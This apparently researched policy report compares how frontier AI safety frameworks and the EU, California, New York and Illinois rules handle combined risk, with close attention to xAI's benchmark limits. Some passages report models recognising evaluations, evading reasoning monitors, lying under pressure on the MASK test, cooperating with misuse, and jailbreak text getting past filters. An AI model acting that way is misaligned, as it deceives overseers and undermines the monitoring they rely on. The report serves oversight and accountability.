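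About two weeks later, Google opened the model to paying subscribers and developers. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes the protections on this version. In Google's tests, the model refused dangerous requests such as writing exploit code or making biological weapons. Three layers of defence check for jailbreaks. One examines the request and the conversation, another looks for harmful inputs that seem innocent, and the last monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. The model followed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7% of tests. Another monitor reads an agent's actions and reasoning to catch misaligned behaviour.

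This sequence fits the framework. The company doesn't need misuse safeguards for internal use, so its own teams could use Argon without cyber guardrails. The trusted defenders were outside users, but the framework lets the company take into account that a small release to vetted people poses less risk. For the public, the company relied on refusals and monitoring instead of vetting. Keeping the categories separate also let the company adjust the cyber safeguards for one group without removing those for biology.

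It is harder to judge whether the dangers interact. Argon may be close to the thresholds for both hacking and evading oversight, and the combination is more relevant because internal teams were using the model without cyber guardrails. Google DeepMind could consider the combination when assessing misalignment risk, because its framework allows that assessment to cover the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the company's defences. But the framework doesn't require a separate check of the two abilities together.

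In a post on its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) uses the word "holistic" for assessments that include identifying risks, analysing capabilities and deciding explicitly whether the risks are acceptable. The Argon report also uses it in the titles of two sections, one on automated research and one on loss of control. Each section brings together different kinds of evidence about that one danger, so "holistic" in these titles does not refer to a judgement across biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.

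In his review, Mowshowitz advises caution about the findings because Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, and he thinks it is unclear how much this affected the results. In one case, the model reasoned that hijacking a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper, so it must not do it. A model that behaves well because it expects researchers to write about it may behave differently when it doesn't expect that. The same awareness could also lead a model to hold back on capability tests, a danger OpenAI had studied in Astra.

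The model can also often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, though this makes it worse at hard tasks. Google DeepMind considers such monitoring one of its most effective techniques. The monitoring helps protect against both misuse and misalignment, so a weakness in it could affect several risks that the company accepts separately.

Mowshowitz found the report frustrating because it often gave scores without enough information to interpret them. He still thought Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had so far made reasonable release decisions in practice. He worried that all three increasingly run many tests and then judge the results as a whole, which works only if the people in charge take safety seriously.

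### Graded levels, single thresholds and coloured zones

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* grades each capability it tracks on several levels, while Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets critical capability thresholds. Both are on METR's list of published policies. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, use coloured zones in their joint framework.

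These formats differ in how much information they leave for an aggregation rule. If each category has a single threshold, set at high, Model A's three medium ratings are all recorded as "below", and so are the ratings of a model that is low in every category.

Graded levels preserve differences in risk. A developer could set a model's overall rating to its highest rating in any category, or require an extra review of any model rated medium in three categories. Coloured zones can also preserve these differences if there is a zone between safe and unacceptable. A developer could give the whole model its worst colour, or treat three results in the middle zone as a reason to delay release.

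Google DeepMind has a tracked level below the critical level for CBRN, but not for cyber or harmful manipulation. A model that could help cause significant but not severe harm would therefore reach a level if the danger were chemical, but not if it were a cyberattack. The company would have to add the missing levels before it could count how many moderate risks a model poses.

A rating format makes a rule for combining ratings possible but does not specify one. Two developers could use the same four grades, but one could release any model that passes each category separately while the other limits the number of medium ratings. Their published ratings would look alike, so readers would need the text on release decisions to distinguish the policies.

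## Frameworks that use numeric scores and benchmark limits

NVIDIA scores a model from 1 to 5 on three attributes and gives it the highest of the three scores. From August 2025 to June 2026, xAI set maximum failure rates on two tests as conditions for release. These two frameworks come closest to using arithmetic, but neither adds a model's risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control into one total.

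### NVIDIA's model score

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe NVIDIA's method, which has two stages. In the first, while engineers are still designing a product, they score its intended use (u), its capabilities (c) and its autonomy (a). The model's score is

M = max(u, c, a).

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | What NVIDIA requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
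| 1 | Retail, entertainment | Object detection, translation | Answers requests only | Engineers document test results |
| 2 | Finance, education | Text generation, visual reasoning | Deterministic agent | The same |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic review |
| 4 | Defence and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed risk assessment, approved by the head of the business unit |
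| 5 | No example given | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent that needs no approval from its user | Detailed risk assessment, approved by an independent committee |

If a shop uses an object-detection model to count its customers, the model scores 1 on every attribute, so M = 1 and the engineers only have to document their test results. If a hospital uses the same model to track surgical instruments, M = max(3, 1, 1) = 3. If the shop builds the model into an agent that locks the doors without human approval, M = max(1, 1, 5) = 5, and an independent committee has to approve a detailed risk assessment, as it would for a frontier model.

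NVIDIA's rule works like OpenAI's highest-category rule of 2023, but OpenAI's four ratings each measured a danger, whereas NVIDIA's three attributes describe the product. Tests of whether a model can help with hacking or making pathogens don't affect the score. NVIDIA gives any frontier model a 5 because nobody has defined everything it can do, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen gets the same score as one that couldn't.

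NVIDIA's score determines who has to approve the assessment, and no score rules out a release. Ordinary safeguards can't lower the score, but NVIDIA can reduce a 5 to a 4 by testing the model under well-defined conditions and then using technical controls to prevent its use outside them. The head of the business unit can then approve the assessment instead of the committee. NVIDIA wrote in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, so it had not yet had to apply this rule to one of its own.

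### NVIDIA's hazard score

In the second stage, assessors list the hazards a product might create and score each one from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability).

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4. The other four factors are each 0.5, 1 or 2, and a higher number means the hazard lasts longer, begins faster, or is harder to detect or predict. Each bracket is therefore at most 4, so the highest possible score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

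Simkin and colleagues give disinformation as an example, with a score of 49 that three safeguards reduce to 5. The scale can't produce 49, because the next possible score after 48 is 64. Starting from 48, the calculation could be:

| | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 4 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 48 |
| Rate limits and a hidden watermark | 4 | 2 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 20 |
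| The same, plus a filter on harmful prompts | 1 | 2 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 5 |

The score reaches 5 only if the filter reduces disinformation from the highest frequency level to the lowest. A real assessment would need evidence that the filter works that well.

The product has no clear meaning, for the same reason that labels in a risk matrix can't be multiplied. NVIDIA's formula also omits the size of the harm, such as how many people are hurt, because it calculates severity only from duration and speed of onset. Suppose an assessor considers help with a biological weapon very unlikely, permanent, rapid, hard to detect and random. The score is 1 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 9. A chatbot that often gives customers the wrong opening hours might score 4 × (0.5 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 30. Another assessor might choose different numbers, but none of the formula's inputs would reflect that the weapon could kill thousands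 of people.

NVIDIA considers the exact figures less informative than comparisons between models and between kinds of risk. But in this example, the comparison itself is wrong. The company refers to the "cumulative risk" from a product's hazards but gives no formula for adding them up. The scale also has no score above which NVIDIA must withhold a product.

### Tables at Cohere and Naver, and Magic's coding score

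Cohere and Naver, two other companies on METR's list, also combine several factors. Cohere considers how likely and how severe a harm would be in the setting where its customers use a model. Naver considers an AI system's purpose and how much it needs safety guardrails, which together determine how the company may deploy it. Both methods combine facts about a single harm or use, so they don't show whether moderate risks in biology and cybersecurity are acceptable together.

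Magic, a company that builds coding models, set a benchmark limit in its 2024 *AGI Readiness Policy*. If a model solved more than 50% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Magic would adopt a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities and plan safeguards before developing the model much further or releasing it to the public.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), developers typically use one kind of threshold to identify abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and another to decide whether training or deployment is acceptable. Magic's 50% benchmark limit comes even earlier than the first kind, because programming skill is only a sign that a model may have dangerous abilities.

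The coding score therefore can't measure total risk. Suppose two models both score 60%, but only one has learned a lot of virology. Both need the full tests, which should show that one is more dangerous. A third model might know just as much virology but score 45% because it is a poor programmer, so it would not trigger the tests. A coding benchmark is a reasonable trigger for a company that makes coding models, since their general ability probably rises with their programming ability. But it works only once, because a model that scores 90% triggers the same tests as one that scores 51%.

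### xAI's two limits

xAI used benchmark results to decide whether a release was acceptable. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) had left its limits open, with examples such as 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists average 22.1%. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, then set two limits as "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment":

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
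- The model's dishonesty rate on MASK, a public test of 1,000 questions, must be below 1 in 2.

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then ask it separately what it believes and compare the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

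If a is the answer rate and d is the dishonesty rate, xAI may deploy a model only if

a < 0.05 and d < 0.5.

Each category has its own numerical limit, so a model that scores 4.9% on one and 49% on the other passes, just as a model that scores zero on both does. xAI's framework set no numerical limit for cyberattacks. The company relied on refusals there because independent tests found that its models performed below human professionals.

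Failing one limit should block release, but another passage in xAI's framework weakens that rule. It says xAI would "balance various factors" when deciding on deployment, and that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks found on a benchmark. It gives the sensible example of a model that poses a high risk of malicious hacking but might still do more good than harm in the hands of trusted defenders. But the passage isn't limited to such cases, so xAI could use it to release a model that had failed either limit.

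xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the August document in December and was written to comply with California law, kept both limits and the passage on benefits.

### The limits and the model cards

xAI publishes test results in a model card for each major release, so readers can compare them with the limits.

| Model | Card published | Dishonesty on MASK | Below 50%? |
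|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Yes |

xAI released all of these models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the framework. In it, xAI wrote that the result did not "pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The framework has no such exception, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat.

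xAI's explanation for the high rate is also interesting. It thought that safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every question that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. If so, training meant to limit misuse had made the model worse on the other limit.

Grok 4 Fast shows that a developer needs an aggregation rule even for one test of one model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the model passed a test with reasoning on and failed it with reasoning off. Customers could use either mode. xAI's framework doesn't specify whether to use the better result, the worse result, or the average, which is 55% and also fails. xAI concluded that the model posed a low risk overall, and advised developers who need truthful answers to keep reasoning on.

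Grok 4.1's pass with reasoning was also very narrow. If MASK's 1,000 questions are a random sample of similar situations, a measured rate of 49% is consistent with a true rate from about 46% to 52%. A stricter framework could have required the whole range to be below the limit.

The biology and chemistry limit is harder to check. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the input filter, which screens users' questions, missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry ones. The miss rates for direct questions are within the 5% limit, but the framework doesn't specify whether the limit also applies to questions with such text added. The model itself may also refuse questions that get past the filter, so a missed question isn't always answered.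 xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests but gives no percentage to compare with the limit.

### How well the limits track harm

Even if a model meets the 1-in-20 limit, a determined user can have a much higher chance of getting an answer by rewording a question and trying again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of working, the user would have a 51% chance of getting at least one answer in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴). In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and xAI might notice the user and block the account. But an attacker can choose the wording that works, so an average over a fixed set of questions may be a poor guide to what the attacker can learn.

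The link between MASK and catastrophe is weaker still. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the test has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI used the test because it thought a tendency to deceive might increase the risk of losing control of a model. This seems plausible, but a model could answer MASK's questions honestly and still sabotage its developer's research. A limit of one half is also generous, because it allows a model to lie under pressure almost half the time.

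A developer can also lower the dishonesty rate quite easily. When xAI added a short instruction telling Grok 4 Fast to be truthful, the rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without it. The instruction would make the product more honest if xAI or its customers used it, but the version xAI deployed had no such explicit instruction. The test may therefore measure how well a model follows instructions about honesty as much as any tendency of its own to deceive.

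Grok 4.20 is the clearest case of one risk falling while another rose. Its dishonesty rate was 27%, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI thought this might be because the model followed instructions better, which also made it easier to misuse. When the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of test scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4. It also carried out 30% of the malicious tasks on AgentHarm, a test of models acting as agents, compared with 14% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning.

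Neither of xAI's limits covered these results. Grok 4.20 improved on the measures that counted for release. xAI used its judgement to weigh the gains in honesty against the losses elsewhere, and concluded that, with its safeguards, the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones.

A MASK score may also be too low if the model recognises the test, a problem that came up in Gemini 4 Argon's tests too. In 9% of cases in xAI's audits of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and xAI noted that the model could have been aware of this in other cases without mentioning it.

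Saturation is a problem for limits on capability, because a limit that every new model exceeds cannot distinguish between models. On the virology test from xAI's 2025 draft, the relatively weak Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7% without safeguards, and Grok 4.1 scored 61%. If xAI had applied its example limit of 15% to models without safeguards, every later model would have failed. xAI could have applied the limit with safeguards on, but the score would then have depended mostly on how often the model refused.

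### xAI's return to overall judgement

xAI dropped both limits in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026. The framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It requires xAI to determine whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable before it goes ahead with a model. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

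The new framework is stricter in some ways. It covers more dangers, addresses total risk, and no longer includes the passage that let benefits outweigh a benchmark result. In the earlier versions, xAI had promised to add limits on other benchmarks, which could have covered some of the same dangers with numbers, but it instead removed the two limits it had. The framework now refers to "risk tiers" for each category without defining them, and it gives no method for combining the four risks into an overall one.

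xAI's next model card, the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026), describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold". The model scored 65.5% on the virology test, almost three times the experts' average, but the card's section on biology doesn't specify the threshold. Under the earlier frameworks, a reader could at least have checked for an answer rate above 5%, whereas now xAI can call a result acceptable without giving readers a number to compare it with.

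### The case for a flawed number

xAI's limits were poor measures of danger, but they made one kind of criticism very easy. The critic at AI Lab Watch needed only two published figures, 50% and 71.9%, to show that xAI had released a model above its own limit. The LessWrong version of the post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that the limit applied whatever the model's intended use. Nobody needed inside information or had to interpret a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize", as critics of OpenAI do.

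The same critic considers the limits nearly meaningless and thinks that meeting them is little evidence of safety. That is probably right, but exceeding a limit can still be informative. Although the 71.9% result reveals little about whether Grok Code Fast 1 could cause a catastrophe, it shows that xAI was willing to set aside its own release condition within a week, which helps in judging its other promises.

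How easily outsiders can check a published score depends on the test behind it. Anyone with access to a Grok model can run the standard version of MASK on it, but the biology and chemistry questions are internal, so outsiders have to trust xAI's figures for the limit that bears more directly on mass casualties. Those figures can be wrong. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that its earlier results on a broader set of harmful requests came only from the English prompts, although the set covered several languages, a mistake outsiders could hardly have found themselves. xAI also revised its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing it, correcting the results of four tests, including MASK.

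xAI could have kept the advantages of numbers and fixed some of their faults. It could have specified that every mode it sells must pass, including under attack, and required a margin for sampling error. Grok 4 Fast would then have failed in September 2025 unless xAI withheld the mode without reasoning or made it more honest. Such limits would still have missed dangers that the tests don't measure, so xAI would have needed judgement as well. But it could have used that judgement only to block models that passed the tests, and not to release models that failed them.

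## What European and American law asks about overall risk

When xAI promised to judge each risk "and the overall systemic risk", it used a phrase from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. A developer that signs the Code must determine that its model's total risk is acceptable, but can choose how to work out that total. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but doesn't mention total risk. New York and Illinois have passed laws closely modelled on California's.

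The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has a chapter on these duties. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

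### Each risk and the total

A signatory always has to assess four risks (cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation) along with any others it identifies. For each one, it estimates the probability and severity of harm. Measure 4.1 of the Code then requires the developer to:

- define measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
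- describe how it will use them to determine whether "each identified systemic risk" and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable;
- justify how this ensures that both are acceptable.

Developers may use other criteria instead of tiers for some risks, but not for the four they must always assess. Manipulation is one of those four, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for it, so the framework does not appear to meet this requirement.

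Measure 4.1 requires the developer to find both each separate risk and the overall risk acceptable. It does not prescribe a method for combining the separate risks or set a limit on the overall risk.

It also doesn't require separate criteria for the total. The developer applies its criteria "to each identified systemic risk" and uses the results to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. A company could therefore write a rule that the overall risk is acceptable whenever every separate risk is. That reading would make the words "overall systemic risk" redundant, which is a reason to doubt that the drafters intended it. To justify the rule, the company would also have to explain why several risks just within their limits can't add up to an unacceptable total.

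Model A, the invented model rated medium in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose medium is the highest acceptable rating for each risk and the model is rated low for manipulation. Its developer could plausibly propose any of these rules:

| Overall risk is acceptable if | Verdict on Model A | What the developer has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Every separate risk is acceptable | Acceptable | Several risks at their limits are not too much together |
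| No more than two risks are at their limits | Unacceptable | Why two are acceptable and three are not |
| The yearly probabilities of severe harm add up to less than 2% | Depends on the estimates | The estimates and the 2% limit |
| A safety committee judges it acceptable | Depends on the committee | How the committee's judgement keeps the total acceptable |

The Code also lets developers express their risk estimates as a label such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs a probability such as "unlikely" with an impact such as "high", or numerical ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. Only the numerical ranges would let a developer calculate total expected harm.

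### Safety margins and the decision to proceed

When a developer applies its criteria to a risk, it must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that users get around.

Each margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the Code doesn't mention a further margin for overall risk. A developer might want one, because it can be less sure that all four verdicts are right than that any single one is. Suppose each of four margins has a 5% chance of being too small. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one margin is too small is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If the errors share a cause, such as a model that deliberately underperforms on every test, that chance is lower, but several margins are more likely to be too small at once.

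Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop the model further, put it on the market or use it only if "the systemic risks stemming from the model" are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon will not be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing a model that is already on sale. It must then repeat the assessment. The Seoul commitments set a similar condition but don't specify whether total risk counts toward it.

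Under Measure 4.2, an unacceptable overall risk probably blocks a release even if each risk is acceptable separately. A company might argue otherwise because Measure 4.2 doesn't repeat the word "overall", but the measure refers back to the determination under Measure 4.1, which covers both individual and overall risk. Signatories are also to interpret the Code's measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

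Before putting a model on the market, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that justification would fail, and how the company decided to proceed. The AI Office also gets the unredacted framework, so it could ask a company why it considers three risks at their limits acceptable together. Whether it asks will depend partly on how many staff it has. When the chapter came out, the experts who had led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

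### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to follow the Code, though METR cautions that its template may not fully comply.

The August 2025 version sets quite exact thresholds for separate risks. A model reaches the cyber tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. Each tier has its own safeguards, such as identity checks for customers who want to use the model's advanced cyber abilities.

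For overall risk, the template lists only the kinds of evidence the company will consider, including test results, the likelihood and severity of harm, and safety margins. The company compares the model with its risk tiers, accounts for its safeguards, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Under the template, an unacceptable overall risk is enough to stop development, release or use.

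Suppose one model can handle seven-hour tasks in both hacking and machine learning, and another can handle seven-hour hacking tasks but no machine learning. Neither has reached either tier. A company using the template might rate the first model's overall risk higher, or it might find both acceptable without comparing them.

In a note to developers, METR suggests three ways to judge the total:

- **A limit on an outcome**, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This can combine risks from different categories, since a criminal's cyberattack and a loss of control could both damage a power grid. But it covers only one kind of harm, so the company would need more limits for deaths from a pathogen or other outcomes.
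- **A list of severe outcomes to avoid**, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The company would still have to decide how likely each outcome may be.
- **Impact multiplied by likelihood**, a suggestion from the US standards agency NIST. This measures one risk at a time, so the company would still need a way to combine the results.

None of these is a complete aggregation rule. When METR revised the template in November 2025, it kept only the NIST suggestion and added an example of a decision process. In that example, internal and external teams review the proposed decision and report to a risk oversight function in the company, which can ask for more tests or safeguards before it decides. More people could then notice a dangerous combination, but they would still have no agreed limit to compare it with.

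The template does cover one connection between risks. It has a separate tier for models able to sabotage safety-critical work inside the company, because such sabotage could disrupt the management of every other risk. A company could tighten its other limits once a model reaches that tier, but the template doesn't include this step.

METR also writes that it does not believe the revised template reduces risks to acceptable levels. Its note tells developers that the Code requires them to define some process in advance, so the gap should not be read as advice to leave overall risk vague. A company that copied the template without adding a process might not comply.

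### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include:

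- defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

The thresholds may have several tiers, but the law doesn't set their level or number. The developer only has to describe its approach and follow it. It doesn't have to find the risk acceptable before release, either for one category or in total.

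The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits which harms can be added together. It covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The definition can cover a model that escapes and then attacks a hospital network, because the two dangers are part of one incident. Twenty separate cyberattacks that each cause $100 million in damage would total $2 billion, but none would meet the threshold.

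New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) praised an earlier version of the bill for requiring companies to have reasonable safety protocols, which would have been a stricter test than requiring them to follow whatever protocols they had written. The legislature later amended the act, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) now places all three states' laws on "the same core regulatory template".

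Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three and lists no duty to assess combined risk in any of them, and the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) doesn't mention one either.

| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
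|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | July 2025 (Code published) | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Separate risks | Must be acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Developer describes its thresholds | As in California | As in California |
| Overall risk | Must be acceptable; developer chooses the method | No test | No duty listed | No duty listed |
| Check on compliance | Developer reviews itself at least yearly and reports to the AI Office | No audit required | No audit required | Independent audit every year |
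| Highest penalty | Not set in the Code's chapter | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. From 2028, an independent auditor will examine whether each large developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes following the developer's own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

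The auditor measures the developer against the developer's own framework, so the audit will be only as strict as that framework. If a framework forbids release when three risks are at their limits, the auditor can count the risks at their limits. But if the framework commits the developer only to an overall assessment, the auditor can confirm that the assessment exists but has no stated limit to compare its conclusion with.

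### Why a vague rule is safer for the company

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises.

Suppose two companies each release a model like Model A. One company's framework forbids the release of any model rated medium or higher in three categories. The other company's framework allows release if the company "judges the overall risk acceptable in light of all the evidence". The models are equally dangerous, but only the company with the precise rule has clearly broken its framework, as its own ratings show. To penalise the other company, the attorney general would probably have to show that nobody made the judgement, or that the company misled the public about it.

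Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company could comply with SB 53 while admitting that it does almost nothing about these risks, and could drop any commitment by publishing an updated policy. Dropping a commitment is a little harder than that, because the law requires the company to justify any material change publicly. But the company has 30 days to publish the change, so it might amend a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and tell the public weeks later.

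xAI dropped its two numerical limits six months after California's law took effect. That is what one would expect if precise rules create legal risk, though the timing alone doesn't show why xAI did it.

The incentive may be fairly weak, because a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover and a far smaller share for the largest. Lawsuits and bad publicity may matter more to these companies. Vague wording also doesn't protect a company that lies, because California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that privately considered its total risk high could not safely call it low.

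The EU Code pushes companies towards more precision, but mostly about individual risks. Risk tiers must be measurable, but companies only have to describe and justify their method for judging overall risk. The Code also requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. If one developer published a sound method for combining risks, the AI Office would have a better argument that others should do the same.

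### Enforcement so far

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53, shows how a case in California might develop.

If the case reached court, OpenAI's good faith might be only a partial defense. SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. A court could accept that OpenAI sincerely read its rule as requiring safeguards only when a model had both cyber capability and autonomy, and still find that the rule required them without proof of autonomy.

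Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so an investigation that ends without a lawsuit may never become public. From January 2027, California will publish anonymised annual reports on safety incidents and warnings from employees, so readers may not learn which company's framework failed.

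## What outsiders can check with and without a stated rule

A reader checking whether a company followed its framework usually has two documents, the framework and the ratings published with the model. A framework passes a basic test if the reader can tell from these documents whether the framework allowed the company to release the model.

### One set of ratings under four rules

Model D is another invented model. Without safeguards, it is rated high risk in biology and medium risk in cybersecurity and autonomy. Its developer publishes these ratings, releases the model with some safeguards, and announces that it followed its framework.

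| The framework's rule | Could the company release Model D? | When the reader can refute the company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| No release if the highest rating is above medium | No | Immediately |
| No release if any category is above medium | No | Immediately |
| A category above medium needs sufficient safeguards | The reader can't tell | Only if there are no real biology safeguards |
| The company weighs all the evidence | The reader can't tell | Only if it emerges that nobody weighed the evidence |

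The first two rules always block the same models, so a reader loses nothing if a company stops publishing an overall rating but keeps the same fixed limit in every category. (If the limit applies to ratings after safeguards, as OpenAI's did in 2023, the reader needs those ratings too.)

The word "sufficient" makes the third rule much harder to check, because the reader needs to know both how well the safeguards work and how well they have to work. For Astra, OpenAI reported only how well they work. If the framework required a refusal rate of at least 95%, the reader could compare the reported figure with that threshold.

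Under holistic judgement, the reader can at most look for inconsistency, such as an earlier refusal to release a model rated no worse than Model D in any category. Even that wouldn't prove a breach, because Model D might have better safeguards.

Suppose that Model D is also medium in biology. The reader can confirm that the first two rules allow its release. But if the company adds that the model's total risk is acceptable, the reader can't use either rule to dispute that, because neither limits total risk. If a rule barred the release of any model with three medium ratings, the reader could check whether the release was allowed by counting the ratings.

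All of this assumes the ratings are correct. If staff lowered the biology rating from high to medium, the release would look acceptable. To catch that, the reader would need the test results and a rule for turning them into a rating.

### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". SaferAI weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, which counted equally toward the overall score.

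Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal by adopting one another's practices.

The study measures what companies promise in their frameworks, so a high score doesn't mean that the promises are good or that the company keeps them. A company could earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to flag any model. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

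All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines how large a severe harm is, but not how likely such harm may be before the company must stop.

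Companies did much better at explaining how they reach a decision. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on having a defined procedure for allowing or refusing development and deployment. A reader can often find out who decides and what they will consider, but not how much risk would make them refuse. A company that hasn't said how much risk it accepts in one category almost certainly hasn't said how much it accepts in total.

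The study also found that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. That seems slightly unfair to xAI, whose limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions was still in force.

### What the averages hide

SaferAI's overall scores are weighted averages, so a company can make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. If SaferAI had scored each company by its weakest area instead, the order would have changed:

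| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Average | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 21% |
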